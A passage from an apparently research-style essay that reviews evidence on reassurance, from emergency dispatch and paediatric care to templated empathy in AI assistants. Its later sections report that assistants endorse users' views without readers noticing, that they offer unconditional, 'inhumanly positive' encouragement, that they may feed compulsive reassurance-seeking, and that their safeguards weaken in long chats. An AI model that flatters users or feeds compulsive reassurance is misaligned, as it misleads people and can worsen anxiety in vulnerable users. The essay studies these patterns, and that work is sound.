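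None of this evidence comes from a trial. Darata gives no figures on how often repetitive persistence works, and takes most of the account from the textbook of the organisation that teaches it. Dispatchers also judge success by whether the caller cooperates for a few minutes, and a caller can cooperate while resenting the reassurance. The benefit might come from the dispatcher's steadiness rather than the repetition, since a fixed sentence is easy to say calmly. Orosco surveyed and interviewed dispatchers in Tempe, Arizona, whose colleagues had nominated them as the best at calming people, and found that staying calm and being patient ranked high among their methods. Still, if these practitioners are even roughly right, some people become calmer after hearing the same reassurance several times in two minutes, so repetition cannot be insulting in itself.

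*Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* reports that dispatchers were encouraging and motivating in 62.1% of cardiac-arrest calls from emotionally stressed callers and 53.8% of calls from others. Dispatchers adjusted only slightly to the caller's stress. The callers had a hard physical task, which may have made encouragement welcome whether or not they were upset. The figures do not measure how often a dispatcher encouraged the same caller or how callers felt about it.

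### What users write back to an assistant

A person being comforted on the telephone can resist in small ways while the other person is still trying to comfort them. They can withhold the "mm" that would encourage the speaker, interrupt, or let a silence grow. An AI assistant receives none of these signals from a user reading its answer. It may have finished three paragraphs of sympathy before the user can reply, so the user must either object in words or let it pass.

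Both forum writers described earlier objected in words. One asked ChatGPT to stop saying "you're not crazy", the kind of correction people often make in conversation, but ChatGPT overcorrected. The other resorted to capital letters. The IAED Journal's *The Angry Caller* explains that angry people raise their voices because they think nobody is listening, and it recommends replying "Let me see if I understand you correctly". More soothing would confirm their suspicion. Both accounts come from the users and not from logs, so we know what ChatGPT said just before each objection only from their descriptions.

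Short replies are harder to interpret. After a negative remark such as "you're not broken", a user's "no" can mean "no, I'm not", which agrees with the assistant. Jefferson examined "no" as a way of acknowledging what somebody has just said, and distinguished negatively phrased remarks from positively phrased ones. Counting every "no" as an objection would overstate how much users mind.

Users who ignore the sympathy and go on to their next question give even less evidence of how they took it, and this is probably the easiest response to an assistant that cannot be hurt. When a user repeats the original question straight after a paragraph of comfort, it is a clearer sign that they did not treat the comfort as an answer, even if they never mention it. Anselmo describes callers who similarly repeat "just send someone here" because the dispatcher's questions do not seem to be getting them any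 help.

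## Does more reassurance harm patients?

Recordings show how people respond to reassurance, but seldom whether they feel better an hour or a month later. Medical researchers have tried to measure these later effects, because doctors and nurses reassure patients every day and many treatment guidelines recommend it. In several of their studies, patients who received more comfort did worse.

Reassurance may frighten patients, make them depend on the doctor for more of it, or leave them feeling that nobody took their symptoms seriously. It may also insult them, but hardly any of these studies measured that. One harm can occur without the others. A child frightened by "don't worry" probably isn't offended, and someone who depends on reassurance may be grateful for every repetition.

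### Comfort and explanation

*Medical reassurance and patients' responses* (Coia and Morley, 1998) divides reassurance into two kinds. Affective reassurance comforts through warmth and sympathy, as when a doctor says "I don't think you should worry". Cognitive reassurance comforts through information, such as what is causing a pain and how long it is likely to last. "You're not broken" is affective because it contains no new information about the listener's situation.

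Coia and Morley drew on research into persuasion to argue that affective reassurance works quickly because it relies on a mental shortcut, such as trusting somebody who seems to care. But the relief soon fades. When the pain returns at home, the doctor is absent and the patient has learned nothing that would help. An explanation takes longer to give and to follow, but it changes what patients believe, and they can keep using it.

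Their boldest claim was that the two kinds of reassurance exclude each other, because comforted patients have too little motivation or mental capacity left to work through an explanation. If the same is true of an assistant's users, a kind opening line would make them take in less of the advice that follows. GPT-5.2's answer about dating opened with comfort, but nobody has tested how much of the rest its readers absorbed.

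*Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies that measured what practitioners did in a consultation and how their patients fared afterwards. It focused mainly on pain with no clear cause. From 16,059 abstracts, the reviewers found only 16 studies that had measured both cognitive and affective reassurance, and they rated eight of these as high in quality.

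| Outcome | Affective reassurance | Cognitive reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, ability to cope or concerns just after the visit | Better in 3 studies, worse in 2, no link in 1 | Better in 8 studies, no link in 1 |
| Symptoms at follow-up | Worse in 3 studies | Better in 7 studies, no link in 2 |
| Later use of health care | No finding reported | Lower in 3 studies |

The three studies that linked comfort to worse symptoms were all high quality. One of them also found that fewer patients returned to work, and another found that patients were less likely to follow their treatment.

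Doctors may have been kindest to the patients who were already doing badly. Two of the three studies adjusted for the patients' condition at the start, and the third found no link between their initial pain and how the consultation went. These results make that explanation less likely, but a doctor can notice despair that a pain score doesn't measure. Randomised trials could have settled the question, but Pincus and colleagues left them out because they wanted to know which features of ordinary consultations predict a good outcome.

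Their categories also fit an assistant's stock phrases rather loosely. They counted empathy, friendliness, attention to distress and generic remarks like "don't worry" as affective reassurance. They counted ruling out a serious disease as cognitive reassurance, although "it isn't cancer" is a denial just as "you're not broken" is. The doctor's denial is informative because an examination or a test usually supports it, while an assistant that has read one question about dating has no comparable evidence.

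In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, Holt, Mansell and colleagues (2017) later measured generic reassurance separately from other kinds. They asked 318 British patients with back pain how much their doctor had encouraged them to voice their concerns, shown interest in them, explained things, and told them that everything would be fine. Generic reassurance, the last of these, did better than Coia and Morley's theory would predict. Patients who reported more of it felt more able to cope and had somewhat less pain three months later, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial condition. Explanation was also linked to less pain, but neither kind was linked to less disability in the adjusted results.

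About a third of the patients were at high psychological risk, meaning they had at least three of four warning signs: anxiety, low mood, fear of physical activity and a tendency to expect the worst. Among them, more generic reassurance was associated with more depression three months later, but it was associated with less among the other patients. This result is fragile because only 142 patients returned the second questionnaire, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable when Holt and colleagues estimated the missing answers. Patients also rated their doctors from memory, up to a month after the visit, so those who were recovering well may have remembered the consultation as kinder than it was.

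### When "don't worry" sounds like a warning

Children tend to be more distressed during injections and blood tests when adults reassure them, and less distressed when adults distract them. McMurtry, Chambers and colleagues asked whether children take phrases like "it's okay" as a sign that the parent is afraid (*When “Don’t Worry” Communicates Fear*, 2010). They filmed 100 children aged five to ten having blood taken with a parent in the room. Each child then watched clips of their parent reassuring or distracting them, and rated how frightened and how happy the parent had been.

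A worried parent may look tense while saying "it's okay", so the children could have been judging the face rather than the words. In a second task, the children therefore watched 12 short videos of an actor playing a parent, one for each combination of facial expression (happy or fearful), tone (rising or falling) and remark (reassurance with information, reassurance without it, or a distraction).

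In both tasks, the children thought the parent was more afraid during reassurance than during distraction. They also gave higher fear ratings when the face looked fearful, and the effect of tone depended on what the actor was saying. The staged videos suggest that the words themselves convey some of the fear, because a real parent's nerves could not affect the actor's face or voice.

This study comes closer than any other clinical study to testing whether reassurance can convey its opposite, as Grice's account of implied meaning would predict. But it compared reassurance with distraction, not with silence. A parent who chats about a birthday party may simply seem relaxed, which would lower the ratings for distraction even if reassurance had not raised them. The children also judged how the parent felt, not what the parent thought of them. A child who decides that Mum is scared draws a conclusion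 about the needle, whereas a user is unlikely to think an assistant is scared for them and more likely to wonder what it has concluded about them.

Carter, Harris and Jordan (2021), in *How nurses use reassurance*, interviewed 18 nurses who work with children, one of whom said that "don't worry actually conveys worry". A few still used such phrases, but most preferred to tell the child how long a procedure would probably hurt and what they could do in the meantime. Needs differed even within one family, where an adolescent was content with fairly general reassurance but his mother wanted to know what the painkillers might do to his liver and kidneys.

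*Can reassurance hurt?* (Zhou and Humphris, 2014) lists three explanations for the link between reassurance and distress, and the warning is only one of them. Comfort may also reward a child for being upset, which encourages the child to keep showing distress. Or the child may already be afraid and take the adult's sympathy as permission to show it. If so, reassurance changes the child's behavior more than the child's feelings, and counting sobs would exaggerate the harm.

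Any risk in reassurance may come from the words, which are all an AI assistant can offer. In *Children’s psychological perceptions and responses to pain and fear during venipuncture*, children described a parent's presence as reassuring, and a nine-year-old said that having her mother beside her made her less scared.

### How often, how long and how early

Zhou and Humphris also produced the most direct evidence against the simple claim that more frequent reassurance does more harm. They analysed 270 videos of dental nurses painting fluoride varnish on nursery-school children's teeth, a painless procedure. *Nurse-child interaction* (2014), a summary by Noldus, the company whose software the researchers used, gives the children's ages as three to five. The researchers counted a nurse's remark as reassurance if it described the procedure as easy ("It's easy-peasy") or the varnish as pleasant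 ("It tastes like bananas"), or told the child not to worry. They counted crying, turning away and saying "no" as distress.

Verbal reassurance from nurses was associated with more than twice as much distress in children as other things the nurses did, such as giving instructions or praise. How often and how long nurses reassured the children were not related to distress, but children were less likely to be distressed when the reassurance came nearer the end. A reassuring touch made no difference.

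"More than twice" probably refers to odds, because *Reassurance and distress behavior in preschool children* (2014) reports using logistic regression, which normally gives results as odds. If a child has a 50% chance of showing distress after an instruction, the odds are 1 to 1. Doubling the odds to 2 to 1 raises the chance to 67%.

Children's distress is associated with being reassured but not with how often they are reassured, which seems odd. Perhaps the first reassurance does the damage, because a child who hears "it won't hurt" realises that it might, and hearing it again adds little. If so, cutting ten reassurances to two would achieve almost nothing, whereas giving none might achieve a good deal. But there may also have been too few children who heard many reassurances to detect an effect of frequency.

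The timing result also has another possible explanation. By the end, most children have found out that the varnish is harmless, so they may be calmer whatever the nurse says. Still, hearing "it won't hurt" after the brush touches a tooth is different from hearing it before, because the child can then check. Zhou and Humphris therefore advise leaving reassurance until late in the procedure, and letting patients express their particular concerns before trying to settle them. The second suggestion applies more readily to an assistant, which often reassures people before they have said what is bothering them.

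Gonzalez, Routh and Armstrong (1993) studied mothers who reassured or distracted their children during injections. According to Zhou and Humphris, who cite this study, changing how often parents made reassuring comments did not alter the adverse effect. This agrees with the dental study and is stronger evidence in one respect, because the researchers changed the frequency instead of only observing it.

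### Does the reassurance cause the distress?

People comfort those who are upset, so reassurance would be associated with distress even if it were harmless or helped only slightly. *Biopsychosocial Contributors to Parent Behaviors during Child Venipuncture* found strong associations between how 61 children behaved during a blood test and how their parents talked to them, but the children's behavior could have influenced how the parents talked. The same problem affects the figures that Carter and colleagues cite from earlier research, in which parents' reassurance accounted for 34% to 53% of the variation in children's distress.

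A study of babies shows how hard it is to tell whether reassurance or distress comes first. *A Longitudinal Examination of Verbal Reassurance During Infant Immunization* used videos of 606 infants getting routine injections. The researchers divided the recordings into five-second intervals and calculated the proportion that contained phrases such as "it's okay" or "you're fine". They also gave each baby a pain score out of ten, based on facial expression, crying and movement. The table gives the reliable correlations for the 455 infants filmed at four months, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

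| When the parent reassured the baby | When the researchers scored the baby's pain | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| In the minute before the needle | Immediately after the needle | 0.12 |
| In the first minute after it | Immediately after the needle | 0.13 |
| In the second minute after it | Immediately after the needle | 0.13 |
| In the second minute after it | One minute after the needle | 0.26 |
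| In the second minute after it | Two minutes after the needle | 0.19 |

The largest correlation is between reassurance in the second minute and pain at the end of the first. Later reassurance cannot cause earlier pain, so this correlation probably reflects parents responding to babies who were still upset. Only the reassurance given before the needle clearly came before the pain, and its correlation of 0.12 with pain accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

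The babies also could not have understood the words, so the link between reassurance and distress at four months cannot depend on inferring why somebody would say "you're fine". A tense voice could explain it, or the parent could be speaking up because the baby is already fretful. Something other than the meaning of the words may therefore produce part of the pattern at any age, which makes the similar pattern in older children weaker evidence for the warning explanation than it first appears.

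*Sequential Analysis of Mothers’ and Fathers’ Reassurance and Children’s Postoperative Distress* examined the order of events second by second in 146 families whose children, aged two to eleven, had just had surgery. Overall, reassurance was associated with more distress. But after a parent's reassurance, wordless distress such as crying was less likely to start, while distress that had already begun was more likely to continue.

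The first half of that result doesn't fit well with the claim that unneeded comfort creates worry, because here comfort seemed to keep calm children calm. The setting may explain this, since a child who hears "it's OK" after an operation can take it to mean that the worst is over, but before an injection can take it as a hint that something is coming. The second half may mean that comfort prolongs crying, or that parents kept reassuring the children who were hardest to settle.

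A randomised trial avoids the problem because the researchers decide who gets reassurance. *The effects of parental reassurance versus distraction on child distress and coping* (Manimala and Blount, 2000) assigned 82 parents and their children, aged about four to six, to one of three groups before the children's preschool injections. The researchers trained some parents to reassure their children and others to distract them, and gave the rest a comparable amount of attention. Children in the reassurance group expressed more fear than those in the other two groups. They also spent more of the procedure restrained than children in the attention group did, and three times as many of them needed restraint as in the distraction group.

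Before the injections, the parents trained to reassure were the least upset and expected to be the most help. Afterwards, they were more distressed than the other parents. Reassuring someone can evidently feel right until you see the result.

This trial shows that reassurance can cause distress, not merely follow it. It also casts some doubt on the frequency results. Parents in the attention group could say "it's okay" as often as they normally would, and reassurance makes up more than a quarter of what adults spontaneously say to children during medical procedures, according to Carter and colleagues. The trial therefore probably compared more reassurance with less, rather than with none. If so, the increase did harm, contrary to what Zhou and Humphris report from Gonzalez's experiment. But the training may also have made parents reassure earlier or sound less natural. Separating these possibilities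 would take a trial in which parents say the same words, starting at the same moment, but a different number of times.

### Patients who feel dismissed

Adults complain that reassurance brushes them off, a complaint small children rarely make. *The Potentially Somatizing Effect of Clinical Consultation* (2014) describes patients whose symptoms no physical disease explains. They come to the doctor as experts on what their symptoms are like, wanting a convincing explanation and support, but often report that the doctor doubted the symptoms were real. Carter and colleagues interviewed nurses, several of whom had met families in this position. Some of these families had seen as many as nine practitioners about a child's pain. The nurses began by making clear that they believed the child.

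Doctors often tell such patients that their symptoms are normal, and Dowrick and colleagues (2004) studied how general practitioners do this. According to Zhou and Humphris's summary, patients accepted reassuring information only if it related to their own emotional concerns. This counts against Coia and Morley's claim that comfort leaves no room for explanation, since these patients seem to have needed the doctor to address their feelings before an explanation could help. It also suggests that sympathy works when it responds to something the patient has said.

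Lawal, Chew and Amir (2026), in *Reassurance through normalization inadvertently suppresses treatment*, tested the effect of a single reassuring remark in 14 online experiments with a total of 9,371 people. Most participants read about a patient visiting a doctor. In one experiment, 400 people read about a friend with menopause symptoms, whose doctor offered a choice between daily medication and simply dealing with the symptoms. Half of them read a version in which the doctor first said that the symptoms were normal and that most people have them at some point. This group was less inclined to choose medication, by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale.

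In another experiment, 395 people read about migraine or dental pain and rated the practitioner. The remark lowered ratings of how seriously the practitioner had taken the patient's concerns by nearly one point out of seven. It did not even make people more likely to agree that the practitioner had offered enough reassurance. Women accounted for most of the drop. Lawal and colleagues connect this with the many women who say doctors have played down their symptoms.

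Feeling that they weren't taken seriously is probably the closest thing to insult that these medical studies measured in patients, and one sentence was enough to produce it. Repetition may have contributed slightly, though. People who read the remark in the first story also gave lower ratings after the second. One doctor's reassurance seems to have affected how they judged the next doctor, much as a user might carry annoyance from one chat to another.

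Lawal and colleagues also investigated why the remark put people off treatment. Readers thought the symptoms were less severe, but this did not explain their choice. They mainly inferred that the practitioner opposed medication, because they assumed there was a reason for calling the symptoms normal. In an experiment with 1,205 people, simply learning that dental pain is common did not put people off treatment, so the practitioner's judgement was responsible rather than the statistic. GPT-5.3's remark that many people struggle with dating is closer to the statistic, but its addition that there is usually nothing wrong with them is closer to the judgement.

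Explaining the reassurance reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the last main experiment, calling the symptoms normal lowered the wish for treatment by 0.94 points compared with leaving the reassurance out. The drop was 0.62 points when the doctor added that, because the symptoms were normal, medicine knew a lot about how to manage them, and 0.44 points when the doctor explicitly supported treatment.

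Of 197 health professionals surveyed, 62% would have told the patient that her symptoms were common or normal, and only 15% of that group thought this would make her less likely to seek treatment. A developer who writes a comforting phrase into an assistant's training examples could easily fail to foresee its effects too. But the participants were judging invented patients and may never have had the symptoms themselves. Someone in real pain might welcome the same reassurance or resent it more.

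Feeling dismissed can have lasting effects. Rutgers' *When doctors dismiss symptoms patients suffer lasting harm* quotes the researcher Bontempo on a patient who now refuses to see a doctor even for problems unrelated to endometriosis. Bontempo advises clinicians to acknowledge what patients are going through even if they can't diagnose it. Patients who feel dismissed may also keep asking. CU Anschutz's *New research investigates how physicians can best reassure patients* mentions the cost of patients who keep looking for answers because they don't feel understood. So when somebody asks for reassurance again, the earlier reassurance may just have been poor.

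### When the relief wears off

Some people ask again even after good reassurance. *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997) followed 60 patients whose stomach camera examination showed no serious illness. The same consultant told each of them there was "nothing seriously wrong". Their worry about their health and their belief that they were ill fell markedly straight afterwards.

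How long the benefit lasted depended on how anxious the patients generally were about their health. Those with low anxiety stayed unworried for the whole year of the study, and those with medium anxiety mostly kept the benefit. In the most anxious group, worry had risen again significantly within 24 hours of a single reassurance backed by a medical test, and it was still elevated a week, a month and a year later.

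Anxious patients may also take in less of what the doctor says. In *Biased perception and recall of reassurance in medical patients*, Lucock, White and colleagues (1998) compared 50 patients' impressions with the doctor's own report. They tentatively concluded that highly anxious patients perceive and remember reassurance as weaker than the doctor meant it to be. The difference was still there after a month but not after a year. So a second reassurance the next day is hardly redundant for such a patient.

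The relief that reassurance brings makes it tempting to go on asking. Zhou and Humphris explain that Warwick and Salkovskis distinguished a symptom from what it means to the patient. Someone with nausea may be less troubled by the nausea than by the thought that stomach cancer is causing it. If a doctor says it isn't, the fear drops, and the relief rewards the patient for having asked. But no answer can make them completely certain, because the doctor may have missed something or the patient may have left out a detail. When the doubt returns, they ask again because asking brought relief last time.

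People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who have persistent unwanted thoughts, may seek reassurance about things other than illness. Someone might ask their partner, "Could I have knocked down a cyclist without noticing?" and ask again ten minutes later. Each answer brings relief, but it also keeps them from finding out that the doubt would have faded without one. Therapists therefore usually try to help people tolerate uncertainty, and may ask the family to stop answering.

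Researchers have applied the same reasoning to physical illness. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (2004) notes that many patients stay anxious in remission and seek reassurance from doctors, which may keep some of them anxious. *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* describes the argument that affective reassurance in particular makes patients dependent on the practitioner, because it lowers their anxiety without giving them anything they can use on their own. The gastroscopy results fit this account but do not prove it. The anxious patients' worry might have returned simply because they were prone to worry, and the study did not measure whether relief made them seek reassurance again.

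Clinicians have now raised this concern about chatbots. In *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (Spichak, 2026), Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College says the nature of language models may reinforce harmful reassurance-seeking in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This may be because a partner eventually gets tired of the same question or starts to suspect a problem, while an assistant keeps answering patiently at any hour. The article also cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of more than 1,800 American adults said they used AI tools for mental health support more than once a week.

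This is an expert's opinion, and Spichak reports no data for it. Jacobson also developed Therabot, a therapy chatbot, so he has some stake in the shortcomings of general assistants. Spichak co-founded a clinic that treats the disorder. The concern is still consistent with how therapists understand the disorder. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a psychologist at Stanford, added that an assistant's safeguards weaken over months of conversation, which would matter most to the people who return most often.

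Someone caught in this loop may thank the assistant for each answer, while the forum writer who kept being told "you're not crazy" had asked ChatGPT to stop. A company that judged reassurance by user satisfaction would probably notice the forum writer's annoyance but count the other person's tenth thank-you as a success.

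## Do users notice when an assistant's sympathy follows a template?

Satisfaction scores may also hide faults in an assistant's sympathy when users are not repeatedly asking for reassurance. When people rate single replies for empathy, AI replies usually score higher than human ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. Yet users complain that assistants' sympathy is hollow.

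In the studies reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), people rated written replies, which is different from receiving them. The raters included medical students and people standing in for patients, and they almost never knew who had written the replies. Most of the studies measured empathy with a single question.

The complaint that an assistant's sympathy is hollow may also concern only one kind of empathy, sharing the person's feelings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people in one experiment and 500 in another rate relationship advice. Advice from a language model scored higher than human advice for understanding the person and for wanting to help, but had no consistent advantage for sharing the person's feelings.

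Users of an assistant also know that a machine wrote the reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated a reply as less empathic when they thought it came from AI, but Festor and colleagues found only limited evidence of this. Knowing that a reply came from AI may therefore explain some of the complaints, but probably not all of them.

### Ten moves in a familiar order

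To examine what the replies contain, Gueorguieva and colleagues divided sympathetic writing into ten discourse moves, which they call tactics. The table uses the same letters they used to describe the order of the moves.

| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation (V) | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment (E) | "You've got this" |
| Reappraisal (R) | "It wasn't your fault" |
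| Paraphrasing (P) | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Information (I) | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Advice (A) | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Assistance | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| Questioning | "How are you feeling?" |
| Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" |

Reassurance can fall under several of these headings, since "You've got this" and "It wasn't your fault" may calm a worry just as well as "You're not overreacting" does. Validation also includes remarks like "I hear you", which acknowledge a feeling without trying to reduce it. Counting validation therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often an assistant reassures people.

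In the first of two studies, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 wrote 303 replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote another 290. Separate raters rated the human replies 3.71 out of 5 for empathy on average, and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. The second study added 2,962 replies from newer versions of the three models and 1,000 popular Reddit comments, bringing the totals to 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones.

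The researchers used the first study to look for an order that many replies shared. They read the replies, ran a computer search over possible patterns, and arrived at a template that begins like this:

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

A question mark means the move is optional. A plus sign means one or more of the moves in the brackets, in any order. The reply may open with "I'm so sorry" before paraphrasing or validating what the person said. It may then express a feeling or offer encouragement before turning to advice, information and more paraphrasing. The longest version of the template adds two more rounds of comfort followed by advice.

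| Writer | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| People with psychology degrees | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |

The last four rows are the fairer test, because the researchers designed the template without using those replies. Replies in these rows matched the template less closely, but the models' replies still matched it much more closely than people's did.

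The template is fairly loose, since each pair of brackets allows many sequences. It has no place for questions, offers of help or personal experiences, so a reply that includes one early on usually won't match it. About 68% of the Reddit commenters talked about their own experiences, while none of the models in the first study did. Some of the gap between people and AI therefore comes from sharing personal experiences, which an assistant can't honestly do.

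The models were also told to write "an appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter. The results therefore show how these models write when someone requests sympathy, but not whether they would comfort a user who only wanted a dinner recipe.

### One reply taken apart

One of the Reddit posts came from someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The table shows how the researchers labelled parts of GPT-4 Turbo's reply.

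| Part of the reply | Move |
|---|---|
| "I'm really sorry to hear that" | Emotional expression |
| The user feels intense rage and frustration while playing | Paraphrasing |
| "It's understandable to" | Validation |
| Feel passionate about something you enjoy | Paraphrasing |
| "but it's concerning that" | Emotional expression |
| The rage is leading to extreme reactions and self-harm | Paraphrasing |
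| Set time limits for gaming | Advice |
| Regular breaks can stop frustration building up | Information |
| Everyone has bad luck, and "it's okay to lose" | Reappraisal |
| Talk to someone you trust | Advice |

The template covers 80.8% of this reply. After it ends, the reply assures the user that they're "not alone in this". The sympathy suits the serious problem described in the post, and much of the advice is sensible. A reader who saw only this reply would have little reason to object to its order.

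A single reply from a model is about as varied as one from a person. The people with psychology degrees used an average of 5.49 different moves per reply, and GPT-4 Turbo used 5.50. The models' replies look less varied only when someone compares several of them. For instance, each model used validation in at least 89% of its replies in both studies, whatever the post was about.

Paraphrasing helps hide the template. The paraphrase in the reply about gaming would make no sense to someone going through a divorce, so its content depends on what the user wrote. But the model would probably paraphrase and validate that person's feelings too. A reply can therefore follow a template and still show that the model took in the message.

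Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the pattern becomes noticeable after several interactions, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Each of their raters judged four to eight replies, one at a time, from a mixture of writers. Researchers need whole conversations to measure a move's stickiness, which is how often it returns in the same assistant's next turn.

### What readers miss in a newer model

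The six models in that research are now old, but a more recent one also comforts users often. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 9,000 first replies by GPT-5.6 Luna to 2,991 Reddit posts, using two other language models to label what the replies did. Validating the user's emotions, calming the user and affirming the user's worth each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies.

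GPT-5.6 wrote a third of the replies without special instructions, a third as a friend and a third as a therapist. Both roles made it more soothing, so the figures for an ordinary chat may be somewhat lower. It also adjusted its comfort to the message, giving more to people who were venting than to people who wanted advice, though it seldom left comfort out. The researchers didn't examine the order of the moves in each reply, so we don't know whether GPT-5.6 follows the older template.

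In a test of what ordinary readers notice, 94 American adults each read one post and three replies to it, then marked which behaviours were present. Two annotators with clinical training had marked many of the same replies. By majority vote, the ordinary readers spotted 86% of the soothing that both annotators had found. But they recognised its absence only 59% of the time, so they often saw soothing where the trained annotators did not.

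Readers found it harder to notice when a reply agreed with the user. They spotted only 18 (60%) of the 30 cases in which both annotators thought the reply endorsed the user's view of events or judgement of other people. They also rated the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful, though the friend's endorsed the user's view more. People can evidently like a reply without noticing this agreement, even when told to look for it. But these readers were judging replies meant to comfort a stranger, and people might read more carefully when a reply is about their own marriage.

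### Thirty-three questions with GPT-4o

Longer conversations give users more chance to notice a habit. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) adapted a procedure that psychologists use to make strangers feel closer. In the first of their two studies, 29 young Koreans each took turns with GPT-4o answering the same 33 questions. The questions moved from easy subjects, such as whom they would invite to dinner, to more personal ones, such as when they had last cried in front of someone. After each set of eleven questions, which took about 15 minutes, participants rated how close they felt to their partner.

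GPT-4o had an assigned personality. It matched some participants' own answers to a questionnaire, reversed the answers of others, and was moderate on every trait for the rest. Afterwards the researchers interviewed everyone about the conversation.

Many participants described receiving generic validation. One felt that GPT-4o was "just picking keywords" from what they had said and returning superficial sympathy. In one exchange, a participant wrote about becoming depressed during the pandemic and then struggling while away from university. GPT-4o replied, "You've had quite a range of experiences," said it was glad that the participant now enjoyed club activities, and suggested moving on to the next question.

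The participant who complained about keywords also noticed that GPT-4o ended nearly every reply with "Shall we move on to the next question?" This is good evidence that people can notice a fixed phrase within one conversation. But the phrase wasn't reassurance, and it would be unwelcome after a painful story even if GPT-4o had used it only once. Like the optimistic remarks Jefferson observed in conversations about troubles, it was an offer to close the subject.

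Closeness nevertheless rose at every stage. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative effect of sharing personal things. Users can apparently grow closer to an assistant while finding some of its replies hollow, which may be why annoyed users don't always leave.

Closeness rose more where GPT-4o cut back on formulaic transitions such as "let's continue". The correlation was −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. This may exaggerate the effect of the phrases, because closeness was rising throughout the session anyway and would tend to correlate negatively with anything that became rarer over the same period. The researchers did not control how often GPT-4o used these transitions.

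### A friendlier tone brought more agreement

The second study, with 53 new participants, tested a fix for these faults. GPT-4o drafted each reply, checked it against a list of rules and rewrote it before the participant saw it. The rules required an informal style, allowed advice or empathy only when the participant's concern fitted GPT-4o's persona, and prohibited asking for the participant's opinion.

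The tone was much more natural in the second study than in the first. A score for informal language rose from 0.24 to 1.09, and formal endings almost vanished. One participant was surprised to feel as if they were talking to a real person. After the first stage, average closeness was 2.87 out of 7, compared with 2.26 in the first study.

Agreement also increased. The researchers counted expressions such as "exactly" and "I agree", and compared the two studies.

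| GPT-4o's persona | First study | Second study | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the participant | 0.10 | 0.20 | 98% |
| Reversed the participant's traits | 0.16 | 0.20 | 25% |

Some participants now found GPT-4o too positive. One said it "kept offering encouragement", which seemed a bit insincere, and another called it "almost too inhumanly positive". Among people with a matching persona, 10 of 16 complained about this, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study. By the third stage, closeness no longer differed reliably between the two studies, though a test that stopped after 15 minutes would have made the new replies look like a clear success.

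Hong and colleagues think the rule about empathy explains the excess. A persona that matched the participant would share more of their concerns, so the rule would allow GPT-4o to offer empathy more often. But the table shows that agreement doubled with a matching persona only because it started lower, and that it ended at the same level as with a reversed one. If participants were reacting to the amount of agreement, the two groups in the second study should have complained about equally, yet the complaints came mostly from those with a matching persona.

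Perhaps agreement seems less meaningful when it comes from a partner who appears to share all your opinions. The counts may also be wrong. They were based on a list of Korean keywords, and in a sample of 200 replies this list missed 51 that human annotators had marked as agreeing. The annotators often disagreed about which replies agreed.

The rule against asking for the participant's opinion may also have contributed. Staff on the child protection helpline often asked small questions that let callers correct them, but this version of GPT-4o had to state its sympathy without asking whether it was right. Because the researchers changed several things at once and recruited different people for each study, we cannot tell which rule caused the complaints.

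The result still makes simple rewording look less promising. GPT-4o sounded less like a machine, but it kept encouraging people, and they noticed.

Standard empathy scores didn't reflect users' complaints. Researchers used an established method for scoring single replies on the conversations of 20 participants who had called GPT-4o's empathy hollow, unconditional or too positive, and 9 who had found it appropriate. The median scores were 0.30 and 0.31, respectively. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. After users had campaigned to keep GPT-4o, it compared several generations of GPT models and found no statistically significant difference in measured empathy.

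### What regular users say about their own chats

People who choose to confide in an assistant are often happier with it than participants in an experiment are. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. They kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and shared 75 of their chats. Twenty-two reported that their mood had improved during or after conversations, and some said they felt heard or validated.

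The participants' chats contained plenty of stock language. Assistants called feelings "completely normal" or "totally understandable", and opened replies with "I hear you" or "That must've felt". They used normalising or validating language with 15 participants, and complimented or encouraged 16. With 12 participants, the assistant repeatedly said it was always available, using phrases like "I'm here whenever you need to talk".

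These repeated reminders don't seem to have offended participants. Volpato and colleagues don't report that anyone minded them, although they didn't ask about this phrase in particular. Many participants said constant availability was one reason they used AI, so the reminders at least concerned something they valued.

Participants complained mainly about other things. Thirteen worried about misleading replies or poor understanding of their situation, and 12 about flattery, dependence or isolation. Some thought the replies were too long, and one found the amount of information overwhelming. Assistants' messages averaged 266 words, compared with 38 for users' messages.

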